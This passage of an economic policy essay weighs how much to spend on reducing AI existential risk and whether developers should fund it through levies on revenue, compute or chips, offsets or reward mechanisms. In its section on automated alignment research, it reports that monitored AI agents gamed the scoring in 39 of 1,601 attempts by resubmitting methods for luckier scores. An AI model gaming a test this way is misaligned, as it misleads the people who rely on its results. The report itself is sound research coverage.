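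The lower bound also shrinks but remains large, at about 0.18 percent of GDP, or $56 billion, a year over ten years. Gilson quotes Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and that still holds after the correction if his guess for η is roughly right.

### How much risk the money would remove

There is very little evidence for that guess. Jones cites no data for η, and no one has measured an effect of past spending on AI risk on the chance of extinction. In his July 2025 slides, he reached the same 1.8 percent with η ten times higher and the risk ten times lower. Across the cases in the table, η ranges from 0.058 to 0.70, but those values follow from the formula he assumed. In his August slides, he calls the argument "incomplete so far" because it doesn't establish how effective mitigation is.

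Growiec and Prettner reach a similarly large figure in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They find that a government acting for everyone's benefit would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid a risk of about 1 percent, which is at the very low end of expert opinion. However, their calculation assumes that the money makes AI safe, so it estimates what that safety is worth but doesn't show that spending can achieve it.

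It is also unclear what the money would be spent on. Jones's figures are for mitigation in general, which could include slowing AI development, guarding against misuse or negotiating treaties, as well as research, so they are not a recommended budget for research grants. He also does not say who should pay. He ends the paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, to fund safety research, but does not answer.

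In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, doubts that mitigation can be separated from the pace of AI development. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI is built. Lashkari also compares Jones's figures with American spending on climate change, at 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP, and on AI investment, at about 1 percent. Even the low end of Jones's range would have matched total American investment in AI at the time.

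The economist Joshua Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, goes further and argues that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI sharply, which he thinks won't happen because AI is too valuable. He also questions the risk itself, since people who profit from a superintelligence would have no reason to threaten it, so it would have no reason to kill them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) likewise objects that Jones assumes a superintelligence with the wrong goals would harm people. These arguments could justify a lower δ for the risk from superintelligence itself. They give little reason to lower the estimated risk that someone uses AI to design a deadly virus, which Jones also counts and which Gans agrees deserves more attention.

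### Other uses for the money

Governments spend far less than this on asteroid defence, which also addresses a threat to everyone. Chevalier estimates that the United States will have spent about $3 billion on it over ten years, and that this halves the chance of a strike that devastates the country. The spending lowers the chance of death over the decade by about 12 in a million for each of 340 million Americans, preventing roughly 4,000 expected deaths. That is about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now. Replacing Jones's figure with Chevalier's would cut the lower bound by nine-tenths and reduce the full model's baseline answer to zero.

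The asteroid budget shows what a government has been willing to pay, which may be less than it should pay. Chevalier suggests that voters find tiny probabilities hard to judge, and that countries leave the cost to each other. People may also regard extinction as less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths, in which case multiplying $10 million by the population is the wrong method. She still finds it hard to dispute Jones's central claim that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk.

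A different objection is that the money could save more lives elsewhere. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, recommended Jones's paper to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter, Midtermist12, replied that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, some 2,000 times less than the $10 million per life in Jones's calculation. Impatient_Longtermist answered that Jones was using the standard method of American policymakers, who count American lives. That defence is fair, since the same comparison would rule out most American spending on road safety. It is weaker for a philanthropist, who can choose between malaria nets and AI research and needs to know what each would achieve per dollar.

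### Whether researchers could use the money

Another commenter on the same forum post worried that spending $100 billion a year would do more harm than good. The commenter argued that people who work on AI risk already accuse each other of making it worse, and that much more money could pay for more mistakes. There are also too few researchers to hire. At $150 an hour, a rate that one recent study paid experienced safety researchers, $310 billion would employ about a million of them full time, but Britain's Alignment Project drew just over 800 applications.

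Part of the reply is that most of the money need not go to researchers. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprinted New York Times column from 2025, suggests that it would also pay for lawyers, diplomats and a lot of computing power. If mitigation means slowing down, much of the cost is income people give up while they wait, as it was during Covid, which requires no hiring. These points support spending on mitigation in general, but they don't show that a research fund could use $310 billion, or even $56 billion. A fund that grew over several years would have more time to train people than one that started at full size.

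Falling returns limit how much is worth spending, even if there are enough researchers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2002 result by Gordon and Loeb on information security. Under broad assumptions, the best level of spending on protection never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss, because the last weaknesses cost the most to fix. The same limit follows from Jones's assumption about how returns fall. In his baseline, the avoidable half of the risk is an expected loss of $50,000 per person, so the most it could be worth spending is about $18,500 per person, or 2.2 percent of GDP a year for ten years. Spending one percent a year is within this limit, but it would be justified only if money reduced the risk more effectively than he assumes.

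### Buying research with computing power

The shortage of researchers would matter less if AI systems could do the research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), published in August by the AI developer Anthropic, tested this on ten ways in which models misbehave, including lying under pressure, flattering users and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model, using about 30 minutes on one chip for each attempt.

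Three to five public tests scored each attempt, and the agents could see one another's results. They were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

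For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with at least a year's experience in safety research to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea, and the team then carried out the ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20 percent. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

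An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960. One person working for eight hours at $150 an hour cost $1,200. The $4 doesn't include the cost of the chips used to train the models or of preparing the tests.

The comparison favoured the agents, because they could learn from failed attempts and the people could not. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. Their monitoring system found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, which they excluded. The cheating was mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a luckier score.

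For problems that already have good tests, the result weakens the objection that researchers are scarce. A funder can now buy hundreds of attempts at such a problem without hiring hundreds of people. But people still have to discover new failures and build reliable tests for them before agents can work on them. Chen and colleagues also warn that dangers that appear only over days of work will need longer and more expensive experiments. The study doesn't supply the missing evidence for η either, since we learn very little about the chance of extinction from a small model that flatters people less. Developers have commercial reasons to fix several of these failures anyway, so public money spent on them might add little.

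If computing power replaces staff, doing more safety research means giving up other uses of the chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator that can take computing power for safety either from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers sacrifices less if they could use more than about 64 percent of a developer's computing power once capability research is finished. Otherwise capability research should contribute too. In the main example, customers give up about two months' worth of services, mostly early in the 18-month period in which AI becomes dangerous. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger was lower to begin with. These reductions are much larger than any in Jones's baseline, but they too depend on an assumption about how much each unit of spending improves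 safety.

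## The case for making developers pay: levies on revenue, computing power or chips

Taxpayers could fund all the shared research that developers neglect, so a levy on developers needs its own justification. Supporters argue that developers should pay to reduce the risk they create, that a charge on risky activity would discourage it, and that developers should help pay for research that benefits them.

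One argument for making developers pay is that they create the risk, which is also the reasoning behind charges on polluters. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of possible AI taxes, Faivre and Cen (2026) count catastrophic risk among AI's externalities, because a developer keeps the profit from a more powerful model while everyone shares the danger. The argument helps decide who should pay but not how much, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the expected harm.

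A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, is meant to discourage an activity by charging an amount equal to the harm it does to others. Suppose a developer expects a $2 million profit from a training run that does $3 million of expected harm to outsiders. A $3 million tax would lead the developer to cancel the run. If the profit were $5 million, the developer would pay the tax and go ahead, and society would be better off on balance.

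Charging developers in proportion to what they gain from the research would raise much less. In the earlier example with five developers, the companies get only a tenth of the marginal benefit and the public gets the rest, so the charge would cover a tenth of the research budget and leave taxpayers to fund nine-tenths. Someone who thinks developers should pay the whole bill has to rely on the argument about who creates the risk.

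### Discouraging an activity or taxing it for money

A levy that stops an activity raises no money from it. Suppose developers use 100 million chip-hours a year, and each dollar of levy per chip-hour cuts their use by 20 million chip-hours. The table shows what different levies would raise in this made-up case.

| Levy per chip-hour | Chip-hours used | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100 million | $0 |
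| $1 | 80 million | $80 million |
| $2.50 | 50 million | $125 million |
| $4 | 20 million | $80 million |
| $5 | 0 | $0 |

A research fund seeking only to maximize its income would choose a levy of $2.50. A $5 levy would suit a regulator that wanted to end the activity, but it would raise nothing for research. Levies of $1 and $4 raise the same amount, but the $1 levy cuts use by a fifth and the $4 levy cuts it by four-fifths.

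The right Pigouvian rate depends on the harm per chip-hour, not on the cost of a good research programme. If the research made AI safer, the rate should fall with the harm, even if researchers still had useful work to do. Faivre and Cen therefore recommend choosing the purpose of a tax before its design. A tax meant to discourage harm should fall on something that firms can reduce and that is closely tied to the harmful activity. A tax meant to raise money can fall on profits or sales, at a rate low enough to leave most decisions unchanged.

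Even a tax on the harmful activity works only if firms switch to something safer. A developer could respond to a charge on training by training a smaller model and giving it more computing power each time it answers a question. That would reduce its bill, but the system might be just as dangerous.

### What the levy could fall on

The table compares five possible levy bases. Tokens are the units of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes.

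| Levy base | What it discourages | How to measure it | How firms could avoid it | Who probably bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Selling AI services, whether risky or not | Company accounts | Bundling AI with other products | Customers and developers |
| Tokens sold | Heavy use of models | Sellers' billing records | Running models in-house | Customers, especially businesses |
| Training compute | Training large models | Data-centre records | Training abroad or just below a threshold | Developers first, customers later |
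| Chips | Building data centres | Chipmakers' sales records | Buying or renting chips abroad | Chipmakers while chips are scarce, otherwise buyers |
| Training data | Using more human-made text and images | Developers' own records | Using AI-generated data | Developers first, customers later |

Revenue is the simplest base for a levy because companies already keep accounts that tax officials can check, but the law would have to define it. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Anthropic counts sales made through cloud companies in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. Without a common definition, two companies could owe different amounts on identical sales.

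A levy on profits would spare companies that are losing money, but for now it would probably collect nothing from either company. The same article gives operating losses of $10.9 billion for OpenAI and $567 million for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing unusually high profits to reach the largest developers, which makes sense only once those developers are profitable.

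Tokens are also easy to count. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by the token, so the company already has the records. A fixed charge per token would raise prices by the largest percentage for small, cheap models, which are probably less dangerous than the frontier ones. Charging a percentage of the price would avoid this, but neither version would cover the training of new models or the use of models that people download and run on their own computers.

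Training compute is closer to the activity that worries people most, since frontier models need so much of it. Faivre and Cen warn that any size threshold would give developers a reason to stay just below it. Without a threshold, the levy would also fall on a small company that retrains an existing model for a hospital, and might discourage useful work. A tax on purchases of data-centre computing would cover both training and use, but a large developer could avoid it by building its own data centres. The law could instead charge for each unit of computing power used, including units from a company's own data centres.

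A levy on chips needs fewer inspections because a few large companies design most of the chips used for AI. It also covers the widest range of uses, since the same chip can train a frontier model or forecast the weather. The levy would not apply to chips already in data centres, which would favour developers that bought early over new competitors.

Data is the weakest of the five bases for this purpose because it is a poor measure of danger. A developer could avoid a charge on human-made training material by switching to AI-generated data and train an equally dangerous model. Such a charge could still help compensate writers and artists, which is the use Faivre and Cen have in mind.

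The company that sends the money to the government may not be the one that ends up poorer. Economists call the final distribution of a tax its incidence. In a simple competitive market, the customers' share of a small tax is:

S / (S + D)

If a 1 percent price rise leads sellers to increase supply by 3 percent and customers to cut their purchases by 1 percent, customers bear three-quarters of the levy through higher prices. If customers can easily switch to something the levy doesn't cover, they cut their purchases by more, and developers bear a larger share.

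Supporters who want the levy to discourage use may welcome higher prices, because a tax on sales reduces demand by raising prices. Those who want developers to pay because they created the risk have more reason to object to them. Nobody has measured S or D for a levy on frontier AI, so we can't say what share customers would pay.

### What a 1 percent levy would raise

OpenAI and Anthropic report their size as annualised revenue, or run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, puts OpenAI's at $50 billion at the end of November, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's at more than $65 billion at the end of July. Neither figure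 is audited. A 1 percent levy on these revenues would cost OpenAI about $500 million a year and Anthropic about $650 million, or about $1.15 billion in total.

Actual sales lead to a similar estimate. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion at OpenAI and about $17 billion at Anthropic. At that rate, their combined annual revenue would be about $108 billion, and the levy would raise about $1.08 billion.

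Spending on data centres and chips is a larger base for a levy. Lashkari, in the discussion of Jones's paper, put American investment in AI at about 1 percent of GDP, or roughly $310 billion a year. A 1 percent levy would raise $3.1 billion. Even if the largest technology companies spent $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, the levy would raise only $7 billion.

The table compares these sums with 1 percent of US GDP, the level of spending that Jones's calculations usually supported.

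| What the government takes 1 percent of | Money raised in a year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue | $1.15 billion | 0.004% |
| American AI investment, on Lashkari's figure | $3.1 billion | 0.01% |
| $700 billion of capital spending | $7 billion | 0.02% |
| US GDP | $310 billion | 1% |

One percent of GDP is about 270 percent of the two developers' revenue. Even $56 billion, the corrected version of Jones's lower bound, is almost half of their revenue. A levy on the largest developers therefore can't pay for mitigation at close to the scale Jones considers.

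But $1.15 billion is a lot of money for research grants. It is more than ten times the combined annual budgets of AISI and CAISI, and about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. The AI sector could fund a large public research programme through a levy that most customers would barely notice.

The income from a levy on revenue would be hard to predict. Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic's annual revenue run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in May. A 1 percent levy would have raised $90 million a year from the company at the December rate and $650 million at the July rate of $65 billion. OpenAI's run rate barely changed between September and November, and Hindustan Times reports that it was nearly 20 percent below the company's internal forecast for the quarter.

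### Why a charge may fail to change the right decisions

A Pigouvian tax works best when the developer and the regulator agree about the danger. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a disagreement between them, with one developer and a population of households over two periods. The developer is more optimistic than the public about the harm to outsiders, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic it is. In the first period, the developer can release its AI to everyone, test it on a limited group or hold it back. A larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is. In the second period, the developer decides whether to sell the AI to everyone or withdraw it.

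Suppose a developer would earn $50 million by releasing an AI system. The regulator expects the release to cause $80 million of harm to outsiders, while the developer expects $20 million. If the government charges the developer afterwards for the actual damage, the developer expects a $20 million bill and releases the system. On the regulator's estimate, society loses $30 million. A charge of $80 million before release would deter the release.

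Guerreiro and colleagues find that such an advance charge can lead to the right decision about full release, but may encourage too much testing beforehand, and the testing can itself harm people. An optimistic developer probably expects good test results that will reduce the later charge, so it values the test more than the regulator does.

Their solution is for the regulator to decide directly. It would either approve the system for immediate release or require a test on a set number of users and use the results to permit or forbid wider release. This gives the best outcome in the model because the model treats the public's beliefs about harm as the correct standard. If the regulator were too pessimistic, it would block useful products. The result also concerns only whether a tax can guide developers' decisions. A government could regulate releases directly and still charge a small levy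 to pay for research.

Another difficulty is that a higher price for computing power makes safety experiments more expensive too. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. The developer with better performance is more likely to win the race, while safety raises the odds of avoiding a disaster. The model uses two equations:

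performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the computing power is. The exponents α and β determine how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. Jensen and colleagues find that, when the developers are identical, a higher price for computing power makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ is greater than α/β.

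For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and a high price makes every developer halve both uses of computing power. If θ is 1.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by about 19 percent, because the systems become less capable and so much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall by about 16 percent, because the loss of safety work matters more than the slower progress.

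No one knows the real value of θ, so we can't use the model to predict which effect a levy would have. Jensen and colleagues also solve it numerically, mostly for two developers, neither of which can leave the race. The model leaves out how a government might spend the money. Publicly funded research that made safety work more productive would raise A for every developer, which could improve safety even when the higher price alone would reduce it.

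Exempting some developers from a levy would give them an advantage similar to a subsidy. In the same model, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can make disaster more likely by intensifying the race. An exemption meant to protect small companies could therefore affect safety in ways its designers did not intend.

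### Whether customers or capability research should give up the computing power

A levy on tokens mainly makes computing power more expensive for customers, while a levy on training mainly makes it more expensive for capability research. Gan's model doesn't include a levy, but it compares whether computing power for safety research should come from customers' use or from capability research.

A given amount of computing power supports the same amount of extra safety research whether it is taken from capability research or from serving customers. Taking it from capability research also slows that research, which gives safety researchers more time. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the computing power that becomes free once capability research is finished.

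That second cost is the reason for Gan's threshold, which is 63.5 percent of a developer's computing power in the main example. Customers get 45 percent of that power during the dangerous period, and the more they could use afterwards, the more they lose from a delay. At the threshold, the value of customer services jumps by 34 percent when capability research ends.

The threshold rises above 100 percent if the regulator is willing to make customers give up about a third of their services instead of 11.5 percent. Taking computing power from capability research then loses less value than taking it from customers, however much they could use later, because the little they still have is very valuable to them. The answer also reverses if capability research already takes more than 64 percent of a developer's computing power. Gan cites one frontier developer whose 2026 accounts show that at least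 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, though that figure may include safety research and internal use as well as capability research.

These results rest on strong assumptions. The model has a single developer, with a deadline in place of competitors. It assumes that computing power doubles every six months, that capability research goes twice as fast when it uses four times as much computing power, and that the danger ends when the AI surpasses human experts. Each increase in capability adds risk, however slowly it happens, and so does each month that a powerful model is in use. Slower research therefore gives safety work more time but prolongs the second kind of risk.

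The paper is a preprint by one economist and has not been peer reviewed by a journal. Gan discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped derive the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and takes responsibility for checking the results. The paper helps identify what a government would need to know, but its results are too uncertain to settle whether a levy should fall on tokens or training.

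### The dispute over a compute tax

A compute tax is a levy on computing power, the chips that provide it or the data centres that hold them. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) argues that such a tax breaks two well-known rules of tax policy. The first is that governments should avoid taxing goods that businesses use to make other goods, because this makes production less efficient and leaves less wealth to share. The second is that they should avoid taxing capital such as data centres, because investors then build less of it and wages may fall.

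A compute tax raises costs for every business that uses computing power, including drug companies looking for new medicines and banks detecting fraud. Albrecht repeats a comparison by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Computing power may also benefit the public when chipmakers learn to make cheaper chips or a developer's work helps others invent new products. Such spillovers could justify a subsidy, but Albrecht is wary of arguments from externalities in general, since people can use them to support almost anything.

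The reply on the blog Bayesian Investor concedes that a compute tax would do significant economic damage. The author proposes it as a temporary measure to prevent a government debt crisis if AI suddenly replaces so many workers that tax revenue collapses. It would come on top of a 30 percent value-added tax and higher taxes on land and companies. The author says Albrecht would be right if the panic over AI turned out to be misplaced.

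Neither writer is discussing a small levy for safety research, and some of Albrecht's objections are weaker against one. The rule against taxing business inputs assumes that prices already reflect any harm to outsiders. Supporters of a Pigouvian tax dispute that. Albrecht also points out that the economic loss from a tax grows with the square of the rate. The loss is therefore small at low rates. If a 1 percent rise in price cuts purchases by 1 percent, a 1 percent levy on $115 billion of sales causes a loss of about $6 million while raising $1.15 billion. At 30 percent, the loss is about $5.2 billion. The loss from the 1 percent levy could be higher, because price rises can accumulate as businesses buy from one another, but it would still be small.

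Albrecht's objection about definitions is harder to answer. A narrow definition of taxable computing power lets companies avoid the tax by relabelling what they do, while a broad one covers video games and perhaps mobile phones. Lobbyists would also ask for exemptions for medicine, climate research and defence. Faivre and Cen also worry about lobbying, because AI companies have much more money and technical knowledge than the people a tax is meant to help. These problems favour a levy on revenue, which requires defining AI sales but not every kind of computing.

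Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, prefer taxing final AI services to taxing productive investment. By Albrecht's account, their tax would exempt sales to other businesses, much as an ordinary sales tax does. That exemption would probably cut the $1.15 billion from a 1 percent research levy by more than half. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, and iXBT reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said the same of his company.

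Some critics object to singling out AI for taxation. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that supporters of a compute tax overlook AI's economic and social benefits. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* argues that taxing income from capital better would do more for workers and public finances than a special AI tax. These are good reasons not to rely on AI levies for general revenue. They also show how a government could fund safety research without an AI levy, but that would abandon the aim of making the companies that create the risk pay to reduce it.

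### Relocation and foreign rivals

A developer could avoid a levy on training by training its models in another country. Albrecht suggests that a compute tax imposed only by the United States would push training to Canada, the Gulf states or wherever else electricity was cheap and taxes were low. The taxing country would then lose both the investment and the revenue, and it would still be exposed to the danger from frontier models trained abroad.

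Bayesian Investor answers that data centres take years to move and that some need to be close to their users. This helps only in the short run, because data centres used for training don't need to be near customers. Developers could therefore escape a permanent levy on training more easily than a temporary one, especially when they are still choosing where to build.

A levy on sales is harder to escape by moving. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, a 2026 conference paper, favours a surcharge at the point of sale partly because it would raise revenue where people use AI. Any developer, American or foreign, that sold to American customers would owe the American levy wherever it trained its models. Exports could be exempt, as they usually are from value-added taxes. The levy would still be difficult to enforce against a foreign seller with no office in the country.

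How much a levy hurts a developer's competitiveness also depends on the rate. According to iXBT, OpenAI's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter of 2026 was −109 percent, meaning it spent about $2.09 for each dollar of revenue. A 1 percent revenue levy would add one cent, raising its costs by less than half a percent. So small an increase is unlikely to decide who leads the AI race, or to slow it much. A levy high enough to discourage frontier development would be far more likely to drive it abroad, so its supporters need international agreement more than supporters of a small research charge do.

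### Whether to reserve the money for research

Earmarking a levy for safety research would help to keep the money out of general spending. Economists object that earmarking sets the budget by how much the levy raises rather than by how much research is worth funding. American fuel taxes, for example, go towards the Highway Trust Fund, which receives less when drivers buy less fuel, even if the roads need as many repairs.

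Spending all of a levy's revenue on safety research, and nothing more, would tie the research budget to AI sales. Whatever the right budget is, there is no reason for it to rise and fall with those sales. In the earlier example, the best total for research was $500 million, a made-up figure. A 1 percent levy on OpenAI and Anthropic would raise $1.15 billion, and if all of it went to research, the last $1 million would bring only about $430,000 in benefits. A government free to move the surplus could use it to fund hospitals or cut taxes. If sales fell and the levy raised only $100 million, valuable research projects would go unfunded.

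Supporters can answer that an ordinary annual budget may match need no better than a levy. Much of the benefit of safety research goes to people in other countries or in the future, who have no vote on the budget, and a five-year project is hard to start on money that may disappear after one year. Faivre and Cen see an advantage in steady income that does not depend on each year's political priorities, but they also recognise that earmarking makes it harder to move money when needs change.

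The government could reduce the problem by deciding the research budget before setting the rate. To raise $500 million from $115 billion of revenue, it would charge 0.43 percent. If revenue doubled and the research need stayed the same, the rate would fall to about 0.22 percent. A reserve could cover the shortfall if sales were lower than expected. Officials would still have to estimate how much research was worth funding, but the budget would no longer rise automatically with AI sales.

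Earmarking a levy for safety research doesn't guarantee more research. A government could put $500 million of levy money into the field and withdraw $500 million that it would otherwise have provided from general taxes. Developers would then be paying for some of the research, but total funding would be the same.

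## The case for setting each developer's fee by its own safety work

Under a levy on revenue, two developers with equal sales pay the same amount, even if one has a large safety team and the other has none. The levy raises money for public research but gives neither company a new reason to do its own. In the earlier example, the five developers would still stop at a total of $10 million, and research funded by the levy would displace some of their own.

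A contribution-tied fee falls when a developer does or funds more safety work. If each extra dollar of research lowers the fee by c dollars, that dollar really costs the developer only 1 − c. In the example, with total research spending of G million dollars, another dollar is worth 10/G dollars to each developer, so they keep going until:

10/G = 1 − c

| Reduction in the fee for each dollar of research | Total research, in millions of dollars |
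|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 25 cents | 13 |
| 50 cents | 20 |
| 80 cents | 50 |
| 98 cents | 500 |

Reducing a developer's fee by 80 cents for each dollar it spends on safety research leads the five developers to spend the $50 million they would have chosen as a group. Each pays a fifth of the cost of its research and gets a fifth of the industry's benefit, so it no longer gains by leaving the work to the other four. A 98-cent reduction leads to the total that is best for society, because a developer that gets 2 percent of society's benefit then pays 2 percent of the cost.

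Developers may also be better placed than anyone else to do some of the work. Iskandar Haykel of the American advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *AI Security Tax Incentives* that developers have the money, the expertise and the closest access to the most advanced models. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, note that outside researchers often can't get enough access to leading models and sometimes lack the computing power to run them. Research on a model's inner workings needs almost complete access to the model, so even a university with a large grant might be unable to do it.

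Somebody has to cover the reduction in the fee. Depending on the design, that may be taxpayers, the developer's rivals or a fund that the developers have already paid into.

### Letting developers spend the levy themselves

An offset lets a developer subtract its own research spending from what it owes:

amount owed = levy rate × levy base − qualifying research

The bill can't fall below zero. Suppose each of the five developers has $1 billion in revenue and faces a levy of 1 percent, or $10 million. A developer that spends $4 million on qualifying research owes the remaining $6 million. Until its spending reaches $10 million, more research costs it nothing, because it would otherwise pay the same money to the government. If the research is of any use to it, it will spend the full $10 million itself, which brings the total for all five to $50 million.

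After that, each dollar of research costs a full dollar again, so no developer spends more. The levy rate therefore determines how much research the developers do. A 10 percent levy would bring the total to $500 million. A 0.2 percent levy would add nothing if the developers were already spending $2 million each. A real government could easily set the rate too low, because developers mostly don't disclose their safety spending. If OpenAI already spent $500 million a year on qualifying research, a 1 percent levy on its $50 billion of annualised revenue would raise no money from the company and add no research.

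An offset also lets the developer choose what to study. When every qualifying project costs it the same, it will choose work that improves its own products over a study of how AI could fail in hospitals. The law could take 80 cents off the levy for each dollar spent on in-house research and a full dollar for each dollar given to outside researchers. The government would then collect some revenue from developers that kept the work in-house.

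Offsets are a general tool in tax policy. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, describes a closely related policy for AI. Developers would have to use part of their computing power for safety research or donate it to non-profits that do such research. They couldn't pay cash instead.

### Rewarding developers that spend more than their rivals

Another design costs the government nothing, because developers that do less research pay those that do more. The economist Josef Falkinger proposed it for public goods in general in *Efficient private provision of public goods* (1996). It compares each contributor with the average of the others:

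payment to a firm = β × (its own contribution − the average contribution of the other firms)

A developer that contributes less than the average has a negative payment, which means it owes money. Each extra dollar a developer contributes raises its payment by the rate, β. If β is 0.8, each extra dollar of research costs the developer 20 cents, and total research in the example rises from $10 million to $50 million.

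Suppose four developers spend $10 million each and the fifth spends nothing. The fifth spends $10 million less than its rivals' average and pays 0.8 times that, or $8 million. Each of the others spends $2.5 million more than its rivals' average and receives 0.8 times that, or $2 million. The government therefore pays out all it collects. Without the rule, the fifth developer gained about $8 million by staying out of a joint budget, but under the rule it is slightly worse off staying out ($28.9 million) than taking part ($29.1 million).

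The payments always cancel out. At a rate of 0.8, each of the five developers bears exactly a fifth of the total cost, no matter which of them did the research, so each wants the total that is best for the group. For n firms, the rate that does this is (n − 1)/n. Bracht, Figuières and Ratto (2004), in *Relative performance of two simple incentive mechanisms in a public good experiment*, point out that the regulator needs to know only the number of firms, not how much each values the public good.

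But the developers still stop at $50 million, because the rule doesn't make them count the public's benefit, which would justify spending another $450 million. A rate of 0.98 would in theory bring the total to $500 million, but the government would have to estimate the public's benefit to set the rate, and the developers would pay the whole bill. Taxpayers could instead add $9 for every $1 from the developers while the rate stays at 0.8, so that each developer's dollar buys ten times as much research. The total would again reach $500 million, with $50 million from developers and $450 million from taxpayers, in proportion to their marginal benefits.

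The rule would need some changes to work for real AI companies. A small developer can't match Google's research budget, so comparing their spending in dollars would penalize the small developer for its size. The government could instead make each company's share of the total cost equal to its share of industry revenue, and the payments would still cancel out. It would also have to require developers to publish their results, because otherwise a developer could keep its results secret while its rivals paid most of the cost.

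Falkinger, Fehr and colleagues (2000), in *A Simple Mechanism for the Efficient Private Provision of Public Goods*, tested the rule in laboratory games with different group sizes and payoffs. In one game, four players each had 50 points to divide between a private activity and one that benefited the whole group. Theory predicts that self-interested players will put a total of 40 points into the shared activity without the rule, and 120 with the rule at a rate of two-thirds. The best total for the group is 160. Contributions moved quickly and strongly towards the efficient level once the rule applied, and the theory predicted behaviour unusually well, according to Bracht and colleagues.

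Bracht and colleagues repeated the test with 54 people playing in pairs. Each pair played 20 rounds without the rule and then 20 with it. The efficient rate for two players is one half, but at exactly that rate many splits of the contributions are equally good for both players, so the experimenters used two lower rates. With another 30 people, they tried a scheme associated with the economist Hal Varian, in which each player could offer to subsidise the other's contributions. Without a scheme, self-interested players would contribute 20 points between them, and the efficient total was 40.

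| Scheme | Predicted total | Average in the last five rounds without it | Average in the last five rounds with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and penalty, rate 1/3 | 30 | 25.1 | 29.0 |
| Reward and penalty, rate 9/19 | 38 | 23.0 | 39.0 |
| Players subsidise each other | 40 | 24.4 | 31.7 |

The higher rate brought the total almost exactly to the efficient level, but only after the players overshot it, with an average of 52 points in the first five rounds. The subsidy scheme did less well, and the players found it harder to understand. Every pair played without a scheme first, so some of the initial jump may have come from starting a new game. The effect of a new game explains less of the difference in the last five rounds, after the players had had time to settle.

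These results are good evidence that people understand the incentive and respond to it. But the computer had an exact record of what each player had contributed, and no government has such a record for developers. A company could label product development as safety research and collect money from more honest rivals.

### Charging for risk and matching what developers give

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), the AI policy researcher Cristian Trout proposes a fee based on danger instead of research spending. Developers of models above a certain size would have to buy a government indemnity for each training run, covering disasters too large for private insurers. For example, if a run had a 0.01 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the fee would be $100 million. Safety work that halved the risk would reduce the fee to $50 million.

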